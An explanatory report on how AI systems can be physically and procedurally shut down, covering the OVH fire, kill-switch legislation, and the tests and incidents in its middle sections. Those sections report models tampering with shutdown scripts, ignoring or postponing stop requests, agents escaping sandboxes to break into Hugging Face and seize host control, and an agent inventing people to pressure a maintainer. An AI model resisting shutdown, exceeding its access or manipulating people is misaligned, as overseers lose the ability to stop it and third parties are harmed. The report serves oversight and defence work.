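On 10 March 2021 a fire destroyed one building and damaged another at a Strasbourg data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVH. France's bureau for industrial accidents (BEA-RI) investigated, and its *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) gives a timeline of the attempts to cut the electricity. The firefighters could not safely use large amounts of water until the power was off.

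| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:35 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 0:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 0:52 | The fire service alerts the grid company |
| 0:58 | The order to cut the site's power goes out |
| 1:13 | OVH disables the backup supplies of the burning building |
| 1:28 | OVH disables the backup supplies of three other buildings |
| 1:50 | The grid company cuts the feed remotely, at a substation upstream |
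| 2:14 | The burning building still has current |
| About 2:30 | The site is electrically safe, by the investigators' estimate |

Cutting the power therefore took about an hour and a half from the order. It may have taken longer, because the same report also records that the site had current until 3:28. By 1:42 the fire had spread through the whole first floor, and the firefighters could no longer keep it from the floors above.

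BEA-RI gives several reasons for the delay. The site had no main switch that staff could easily reach during a fire. The grid company would not send its workers to the substation that supplied the burning building, because OVH owned it, and by the time the workers arrived the fire had made the substation too dangerous to approach. The generators would start automatically whenever the mains failed, so OVH's staff had to disable them before anyone cut the feed. After that, the batteries kept supplying current for about 20 minutes, and nobody at the scene knew beforehand how long they would last.

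During the fire, everyone involved wanted the power off and no intruder was interfering. A planned shutdown should be faster because staff could reach the substations, but the batteries would still supply power for 20 minutes unless someone also disconnected their output. A network link of 800 gigabits per second, the speed NVIDIA gives for its BlueField-4 card, could carry a one-terabyte file of model weights out of the building in ten seconds. An operator who can cut the utility feed but not the battery output should therefore cut the network first.

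Generators can last much longer than batteries. Edison describes a site whose generators ran for nearly a day in *Virginia Data Center Ran Diesel Generators for 24 Hours*. If staff at such a site cut the mains but forgot to shut off the generators, the computers could keep running on generator power.

The investigators wanted operators to be able to isolate a data centre without waiting for an outside company, and to rehearse doing it. In its reply, OVH (2022) said it had introduced emergency procedures for cutting the power quickly and rewritten its electrical documents so that firefighters could follow them. It was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that a fire in one zone would not black out customers in the others. An operator could also use such cut-offs to stop one group of AI servers, but if they are controlled over a network, they need the same protection as a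 management controller.

Fire services elsewhere are starting to plan for data centres. FireRescue1's *Report examines how fire chiefs are preparing for data center emergencies* (2026) describes a survey in which 68% of chiefs expected data centres to change their department's planning. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a steep rise in a register of energy incidents, although the number of data centres has grown too. A fire plan that covers the generators and batteries would work equally well for shutting down a hijacked server.

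### Flaws in batteries and cooling

A large UPS often has a network card, which lets staff check the batteries remotely and lets the UPS signal servers to shut down before the batteries run out. Zaltzman, a researcher at the security company Claroty, and colleagues studied the card of a popular model and found a chain of flaws that let an attacker take control of the whole UPS and shut down servers remotely. They did not have the UPS itself, which costs thousands of dollars and fills a room, so the price of such equipment does little to keep attackers from studying it.

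The team also found flaws in a controller that runs a data centre's cooling system, from the chillers to the air conditioning. An attacker who stopped the cooling could make the servers overheat. The heat would eventually trigger the processors' built-in hardware power-down, but it might damage equipment first.

Both findings concern the fifth test, that outsiders cannot set off a shutdown. A hijacked UPS is less useful to an AI system trying to stay on. The system might make the UPS ignore a remote command to switch off, or falsely report that its output was off, but it could not make the batteries last beyond their charge or close a breaker that someone had opened by hand and locked.

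A switched rack outlet also contains a small networked computer, so the same kinds of flaw could let an intruder turn servers off, turn them back on or falsify the power readings that staff use to check on the management controller. Power equipment therefore needs the same precautions as the controllers, and staff need to know which breaker feeds which rack.

### What is still there when the power returns

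A power cut does not erase the disks, so they still hold a model's weights, along with an agent's notes, its passwords and any program it has set to run at start-up.

Before restoring power, an operator should disconnect the network, turn off automatic start-up and cancel the job in the scheduling software so that no other server runs the job again. The operator can then examine the disks on a machine that does not run the software stored on them.

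The model and the agent that uses it may also be in different places. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today in September 2026 that the model is like an actor and the "harness", the software around it, is like a stage production. If one company's model goes offline, the harness can switch to another's. Nguyen said a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code, small enough to fit almost anywhere, and concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

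That conclusion is too strong for most cases. A harness needs a machine to run on and an account with each company whose model it uses. If the companies can work out which accounts belong to the agent, they can close them without disrupting the internet. Nguyen's argument is harder to answer when the harness can use a model with downloadable weights on a computer that nobody is watching, because then there is no account to close.

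### One building or fifty

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, said in the same article that a kill switch for a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". It might mean pulling a plug, cutting the power or blocking internet access. At the global scale, it might mean shutting down the internet. Shutting down even one building can take an hour and a half if nobody has prepared, as happened in Strasbourg, but better switches and a rehearsed plan could largely solve that problem.

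Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make a similar distinction in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but doubt whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. They rate controls at data centres as technically ready, but say that controls on consumer computers lack even working prototypes.

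Vox points out that large AI services such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Their owners know where those copies are, so they could at least list the sites to cut off, but the list would not include copies that a model had made of itself.

Even a complete list leaves a problem of numbers. Suppose a system runs at 50 sites, and that operators have a 99% chance of cutting each one in time, independently of the others. The chance of cutting all 50 is

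0.99^50 ≈ 61%

so at least one site would stay on in about two attempts out of five.

| Number of sites | All cut, at 99% per site | All cut, at 99.9% per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

For a 99% chance of cutting all 50, each site could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

The failures would probably not be independent. If all 50 sites received the order through one system that failed 1% of the time, and everything else worked, the chance of cutting them all would rise to 99%, but every site would stay on whenever that system failed.

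Missing one site matters less if operators can try again before the surviving copy spreads. Let p be the chance that they find and cut any given site in one round, and suppose each surviving copy starts c new ones before the next round. On average, each round multiplies the number of active sites by

(1 − p)(1 + c)

The system dies out if each copy leaves, on average, fewer than one copy running by the next round of shutdowns. If each round stops 99% of copies, each survivor would have to start more than 99 new ones between rounds for the system to keep growing. If each round stops 60%, an average of more than one and a half would be enough. Large models are hard to copy quickly because they need expensive servers with several GPUs, but smaller ones can run on far more machines.

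The hard part of p is finding the copies. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a system through its internet addresses or marks in the text it produces, but warn that this could be impossible in practice. They also propose making copies harder to start, for instance by having cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites check that each customer is a real person. That would lower c in the formula.

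### RAND's global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It covers three global measures and finds serious problems with each. It does not cover local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

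Nuclear explosions high above the Earth would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The effect on real equipment is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded targets. The pulses could also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

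One way to shut down the internet would be to have the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that traffic follows, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Another would be to turn off the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers are American. However, stored copies of the system's records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

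Cutting the physical connections would be more robust but much slower. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellites would still carry some. All these methods would only contain the AI system, so people would then have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

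**Other AI programs.** One type of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. Another would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, partly because the deleting programs could use whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power. Both ideas are still highly speculative. A program under tight human control might be too weak to defeat the rogue system, and one with more freedom might go rogue itself.

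Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should put most of their effort into preventing such a spread. Vermeer also recommends that they agree on plans with other countries and companies beforehand, because many local shutdowns at once would do less damage than a single global measure and might work better. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

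### The harm to everyone else in the building

On the morning of 7 May 2026, a fire broke out in the power equipment behind a NorthC data centre in the Dutch town of Almere, and the fire service ordered the company to cut all electricity. Fire-resistant walls kept most of the smoke out of the server rooms, according to Techzine's *NorthC*. Much of the disruption to customers therefore seems to have come from the loss of power and cooling, as it would in a deliberate shutdown.

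Techzine's *Fire at Dutch data center has many unintended consequences* lists problems at GP clinics, the national statistics office and a bus company. The bus drivers had trouble reaching their control room and their emergency buttons did not work, but they could still phone the emergency number. Utrecht University closed the next day, partly because its access cards had stopped opening doors. Sanders (2026), in *Universiteit Utrecht claimt schade bij KPN na datacenterbrand*, reports that the university's computer systems were disrupted for at least a week and that it has claimed damages from the telecoms company KPN.

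NorthC expected to need up to 72 hours to install temporary generators, uninterruptible power supplies and more than a kilometre of cable before it could start reconnecting customers. By early June one building was back on the grid, and the other was due to follow at the end of July (Dutch IT Channel, *Brand Almere*). A deliberate cut that left the equipment intact should be much quicker to reverse, though restarting thousands of machines in the right order would still take time.

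The local hospital, by contrast, kept treating patients as usual because it had deliberately spread its work across several data centres. When important customers do this, an operator does less harm by switching off one building. But a company that spreads its AI model across data centres to protect against outages also makes the model harder to stop.

The disruption at Strasbourg was larger by some measures, with about 3.6 million websites unavailable at the worst point. OVH acknowledged that cutting a data centre's power directly affects thousands of customers, and the investigators noted that some of those customers may provide vital services.

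An operator facing a suspected rogue agent would have to weigh the certain harm of a shutdown against an uncertain danger. Vermeer told USA Today that a company which shuts down a data centre risks lawsuits and angry customers, because the shutdown stops everybody's work along with the agent's. If the company is not liable for the damage it causes by keeping the data centre running, a shutdown may never be in its interest.

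The owner can reduce this conflict by separating the machines in advance. AI servers with their own breakers, batteries and network links can be shut off without cutting access to a clinic's records, and staff who know that will have less reason to hesitate.

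## Experiments and incidents in which AI systems met a shutdown

An operator can put the AI servers on their own breakers and rehearse the power cut, but still cannot be sure what the AI system will do when ordered to stop, or how soon someone will give that order. Since at least 2025, researchers have tested how AI models respond to shutdown. Two incidents in July 2026 provide evidence about how long people take to notice a problem and act.

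### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. Each model used a command line to run a small program that fetched the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut the machine down. It could allow the shutdown and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the script and carry on. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model then answered later problems.

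*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that ranked the shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

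The position of the instruction also mattered. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini resisted shutdown in 23.4% of 1,000 runs even when the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, asked it to allow shutdown. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a one-week student project that repeated this test with 100 runs and found a rate of about 15%. The two results are roughly consistent, given the small sample.

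### An unfinished task or a drive to survive

Some early commentary treated these results as evidence of a survival drive. ScienceAlert reported that Palisade's team thought the models were more likely trying to complete their assigned task. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the behaviour to unclear instructions, since the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown.

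When the DeepMind team gave three models clearer instructions that said exactly how to comply, the models stopped interfering with shutdown. They still did not interfere when the instructions added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, although a strong survival drive should have made interference more likely. BlueDot's project also found no interference in 100 runs with the clearer wording, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

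Unclear instructions do not explain everything, however. In BlueDot's first test, o4-mini disregarded a prompt that asked it to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". That wording leaves little doubt about what the developer wanted, although it does not formally rank one order above the other.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risks from Palisade's results. They come from one study of one low-stakes task, and Thorstad thinks the problem is largely limited to Grok 4. That last point is too strong, given the figure for o4-mini. The opposing argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model could have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. Thorstad replies that a model's goals may also include respect for what people want, which could outweigh that reason.

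Designers of shutdown equipment can leave much of this dispute about motive open, because a model that is only trying to finish its arithmetic can edit a script just as effectively as one trying to survive. The motive matters more for whether better wording would solve the problem. If the cause is an unclear instruction, an operator can clarify it, but only for situations the operator has foreseen. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to govern the interruption of AI agents, treats even the firmest instruction as one more consideration for the model to weigh.

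### A stop button on a robot dog

In February 2026, Palisade Research published a test with a physical shutdown button. According to the group's *Technical Report*, a language model controlled a robot dog whose task was to patrol a room. The model received images from the robot's camera and sent movement commands. A big red button in the room was labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

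When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes tried to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the code that handled it. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made interference less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

The ten trials show that a physical button alone does not prevent a model from interfering with a shutdown. They are too few to establish how often this happens, since three in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

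Pressing the physical button only sent a signal, and the shutdown depended on a program that the model could edit. A short press on a PC's power button has the same weakness, but holding the button down does not.

An out-of-band version of the robot's button would cut the battery off from the rest of the robot through a separate controller that the model could not reprogram. Because the robot moves and the button stays in one place, the signal would probably have to travel by radio, and anything that blocked the radio would disable the button. A heartbeat would avoid that problem. The controller would keep the power on only while it received signed messages from the button unit, and pressing the button would stop the messages. However, the robot would also stop whenever it walked out of range.

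### Signed requests to stop

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published a much larger set of tests in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut each one off at a random point, inserted a request to stop and recorded what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, three sets of 50 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions.

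The program around the model let it stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or have the request's digital signature checked first. With these options, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three sets.

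AI systems did not always shut down after confirming that a request was genuine. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the program had confirmed the signature. In one test on another set, the model Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Some models treated a warning about their computing budget as a reason to work faster, even though the warning ended with an order to stop.

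Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without signatures, and planted false shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to obey a genuine request, with signature check | Failed to obey a genuine request, without signature check | Stopped for a planted request, without signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
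| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, Gemini obeyed 96% of genuine shutdown requests but also stopped for most of the planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted request but also nearly half the genuine ones. Other shutdown triggers involve the same conflict between preventing false activation and making sure the trigger can't be blocked. A signature lets a model distinguish genuine requests from planted ones, much as it lets an authenticated watchdog reject a forged ticket.

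The low rates do not show that models have become safer since 2025. Palisade's models could tamper with the shutdown script, whereas Biyani and colleagues blocked any commands the models issued and recorded only their immediate response. A model that would manipulate its operator into never asking for a shutdown would still have scored as fully obedient. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, though this was less likely with the real developer sessions. Two other AI models judged the transcripts and found that those sessions looked about as much like tests as ordinary use did.

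Even a low rate matters when many agents are running. If 10,000 agents each had a 0.3% chance of ignoring a request, about 30 would carry on. Most of them might give no sign of refusing, because in the tests on standard benchmarks the models usually just issued the next command. An operator who monitored only for refusals would miss those agents.

*The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output has no effect until the program that runs the model carries it out. An operator who controls this program can therefore stop the agent by ending the program, regardless of how the model would have responded to a request to stop. The operator can lose that control if the agent takes over the program or the machine it runs on, as agents at OpenAI did in July 2026.

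### From the first attempt to the stop

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but they got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributed most of the activity to a research model that only its staff could use. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

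The agents were looking for ways to pass the test without solving it as intended. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. As in Palisade's experiments, an unfinished task is enough to explain much of what happened.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The timeline below combines their findings with OpenAI's August technical report. Times are in UTC.

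| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to reach the internet without permission and fails |
| 26 May | Agents succeed in reaching the internet, and an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of an internal software service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test but advise that stopping is not required |
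| 5 July | After the service fails, responders find the break-in and take the service offline |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack begins to wind down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
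| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents take full control of a host machine's operating system |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and blocks the test from running |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The activity on OpenAI's own machines on 19 July was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended several days earlier. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the period up to 13 July, so the times for 19 July come only from OpenAI's account.

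### What the agents controlled and what stopped them

On 11 July agents gained administrator rights on at least one Hugging Face server. On 19 July agents gained the same rights on a host machine by exploiting a flaw in its Linux kernel. Hardware shutdown is meant for this kind of takeover. OpenAI reports no tampering below the operating system, for example with firmware, a hypervisor or a management controller.

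Responders used software to end the activity at OpenAI. They stopped the test runs, shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and cut the test environment's outgoing network access. They also reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised. OpenAI's account of the incident mentions no power switch or other hardware cut-off.

Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many agents' runs had stopped on 12 July. They do not know why so many stopped at once, but it was not a deliberate response to the attack, because OpenAI had not yet discovered it.

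A software shutdown was enough partly because the agents did not resist it, as OpenAI describes no attempt by them to prevent responders from ending their runs. The incident therefore shows that AI agents can take over an operating system in practice, but not that a software shutdown would work against agents that used this control to resist it.

A hardware shutdown might also have been less independent than it seemed. The host belonged to a service that OpenAI rented from a cloud company. Customers normally force such machines off through the cloud company's management system, which lies outside the machine's operating system. But the agents had obtained credentials for parts of OpenAI's cloud account and used them to change its network. They also had credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool. If credentials like these also authorised power commands, an intruder could turn a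 stopped machine back on.

The first attempt at containment did not last. OpenAI repaired the compromised service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by just after midnight. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found access keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator control. The staff at Salem had likewise restarted their reactor too soon. A shutdown gives responders time to find the cause and clean the storage, but the problem can recur if they restart before doing both.

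### The UK test

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, also had an incident while testing seven models on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

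The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems, so staff still controlled the machines when they stopped the programs. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that some attempts had failed only because a person was careful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three more incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A mistake in another organisation's test environment had let the models reach the internet.

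### Days to notice, hours to decide, seconds to act

The delay between misconduct and shutdown consists of the time it takes a person or a machine to detect the problem, a person to decide to stop, and the mechanism to act.

| | OpenAI, July | AISI, July |
|---|---|---|
| From misconduct to the alert that led to the stop | 11½ days, counting from 8 July | Up to about three days |
| From the alert to the stop | 5 hours 34 minutes, until responders began ending runs | Less than an hour, until all runs had ended |

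If someone had held down the power button for 15 seconds immediately after OpenAI's alert, the machine would have shut down almost four hours before the agents took over its operating system. Replacing the button with a system that acts in milliseconds, as NVIDIA says its Sentry system does, would have shortened the actual delay of 5 hours 34 minutes by less than 0.1%.

During the Hugging Face attack, AI agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder, or about one every 12 seconds. At that rate, they would complete one action during a long press of the power button and more than 1,600 in 5 hours 34 minutes. The rate on 19 July may have differed, since more or fewer agents may have been at work.

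Faster detection would not have been enough. On 27 June, about a day after agents had taken over the internal service, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Responders correctly traced it to the test and decided to let the test continue. The stop came on 19 July, more than three weeks after the alert, although OpenAI had interrupted the activity for two days in early July. The on-call staff may have seen agents behaving oddly in a test of hacking ability, where some odd behaviour is expected. OpenAI says leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

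AISI's staff had an easier decision than OpenAI's responders because they could see that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real project, and they would lose little by stopping 122 short runs. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of internal accounts, and responders only later connected it with the test. An operator can respond to such an alert faster by recording in advance which agents run on which machines and who may stop them.

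### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed what happens when responders are unsure. It now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If these teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says the monitoring is compulsory for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and tests that involve tools.

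The new rule calls for a pause unless responders have a reason to continue, which reverses the default they followed in July. It works like a heartbeat, where a system shuts down if a regular signal stops arriving. On 27 June responders knew that the alert was real, so the rule would have called for a pause 11 days before agents returned to the internet. On 19 July it would have called for a pause at about 12:33, before the agents took over the host.

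That comparison holds only if the responders would have known what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools to find and stop tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reached that conclusion after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence that the monitoring works than a warning about an attack nobody had yet seen.

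The 30-minute limits also start only once the monitoring has detected something. Much of this monitoring examines a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect the model's actual motives, according to research by Anthropic and others cited in Fortune (2026). Pachocki, of OpenAI, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Monitoring also requires extra computing, which The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts at roughly 20%.

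A pause is less disruptive than a power cut because a training run can usually continue from its last saved state. But frequent false alarms could still make staff impatient, and if they hastily judged an alert to be false, the activity would continue.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This would prevent long delays when staff are asleep or unreachable, but it would not help if they respond and make the wrong decision. The automatic stop should not depend on another AI model agreeing to it. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model.

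The timer's location matters as much as its length. After 15:59 on 19 July, the agents could have reached a timer on the host, and a timer in the cloud account might have accepted the credentials they had taken. It would be safer to run the timer on a separate controller with its own credentials, which would cut the network and then the power unless a person intervened. Ordinary alerts could still lead to a software pause, and the hardware timer would be the backup if the pause did not take effect.

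## What laws and official guidance ask for

OpenAI's rule about pausing when an alert remains unexplained is company policy, so OpenAI can change it. Since July 2026, lawmakers in Washington and advisers to California's governor have proposed legally requiring a way to shut down powerful AI systems. The European Union already has a "stop button" rule for certain uses of AI, and Britain's cybersecurity agency has published advice on emergency controls.

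| Text | Who decides on a shutdown | How fast | Test before an emergency | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The Secretary of Homeland Security | "As soon as practicable" | None in the bill | Introduced on 23 July, not enacted |
| California's recommendations | The developer, or the state if the developer fails to act | The state's order takes effect at once | Regular tests by independent bodies | Not binding |
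| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | No time given | The provider's own assessment, for most listed uses | Law, with a proposal to delay this part |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

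These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. Stopping training is not on the list, although "shut down" could be read to include it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- unintended conduct by the AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
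- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- the system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Resistance to shutdown would justify an emergency order, but the bill does not require a switch that works when a system resists. A company could comply by providing an ordinary software command that a hijacked operating system would ignore.

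After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The bill sets no deadline in hours for these steps. The duty to preserve evidence is another reason to disconnect the network before cutting the power.

The government would check compliance through audits, activity records or inspections after the company confirmed a shutdown. These checks could expose a false report, but they would come too late to find a faulty switch before it was needed. The department might add advance tests when it writes the detailed rules, which are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Its voluntary standards for shutting systems down are not due until 180 days, so companies could have to comply before the standards were available.

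Another clause weakens the incentive to test. A technical defect that breaks the rules does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a company that tests often and repairs what it finds, but a company that never tests might not discover the defect until an emergency, and its 30 days would start then.

The definition of a covered incident also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the attack on Hugging Face was outside the test because it reached another company's servers, but the developer could reply that the test was still running. Unless Congress clarifies this, the emergency power might not cover the kind of incident that prompted the bill.

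PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as in committee. The bill will lapse if the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, does not pass it.

### Two models that Anthropic disabled

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models. Lieu later used the case to argue for the bill. According to Arab48's *مشروع قانون أميركي يقترح "زر قتل" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026), he said the models' skill at cybersecurity had led the Commerce Department to restrict their availability temporarily.

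The government gave an order and the company carried it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would work the same way. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get neither direct access to developers' servers nor a universal switch.

The June order is therefore evidence that a company will comply, at least when the restriction is temporary. It did not test any hardware or show whether the models could have been stopped if Anthropic had refused or an intruder had controlled the servers. It also shows that officials already had some way to restrict a model, so the bill would mainly add a defined procedure and a duty to be technically able to obey.

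### The AI Emergency Button bills

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch. The developer would operate the switch and decide when to use it. The House also has an AI Emergency Button bill.

On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, as Touchberry (2026) reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*. The Senate could still take up the bill under its ordinary procedures.

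If only the developer controls the switch, officials can't misuse it, but the developer may still hesitate to use it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff already had the authority to stop the test and chose not to.

Other members of Congress favour giving officials the power to stop AI models in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which three House members released on 19 November. It would allow this when a model poses a "serious and immediate danger". The article's main criticism is that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence officials would need before acting, so they would have to decide under pressure.

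### California's independent test

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to build in a means of shutdown and undergo outside audits, according to the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but returned to the idea two years later, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, directs state agencies to study whether the law should require a kill switch and whether one would work. The order does not itself require anyone to install one. It also raises the possibility that an "independent verification organization" would check the switch "on an ongoing basis".

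Regular checks are important because AI companies change their software often. Suppose an update breaks the shutdown route once every two years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. The route would be broken about 21% of the time with yearly tests and about 2% of the time with monthly tests. A single inspection when the switch was new would provide almost no information about its condition three years later.

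The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed in November. It proposed that companies develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

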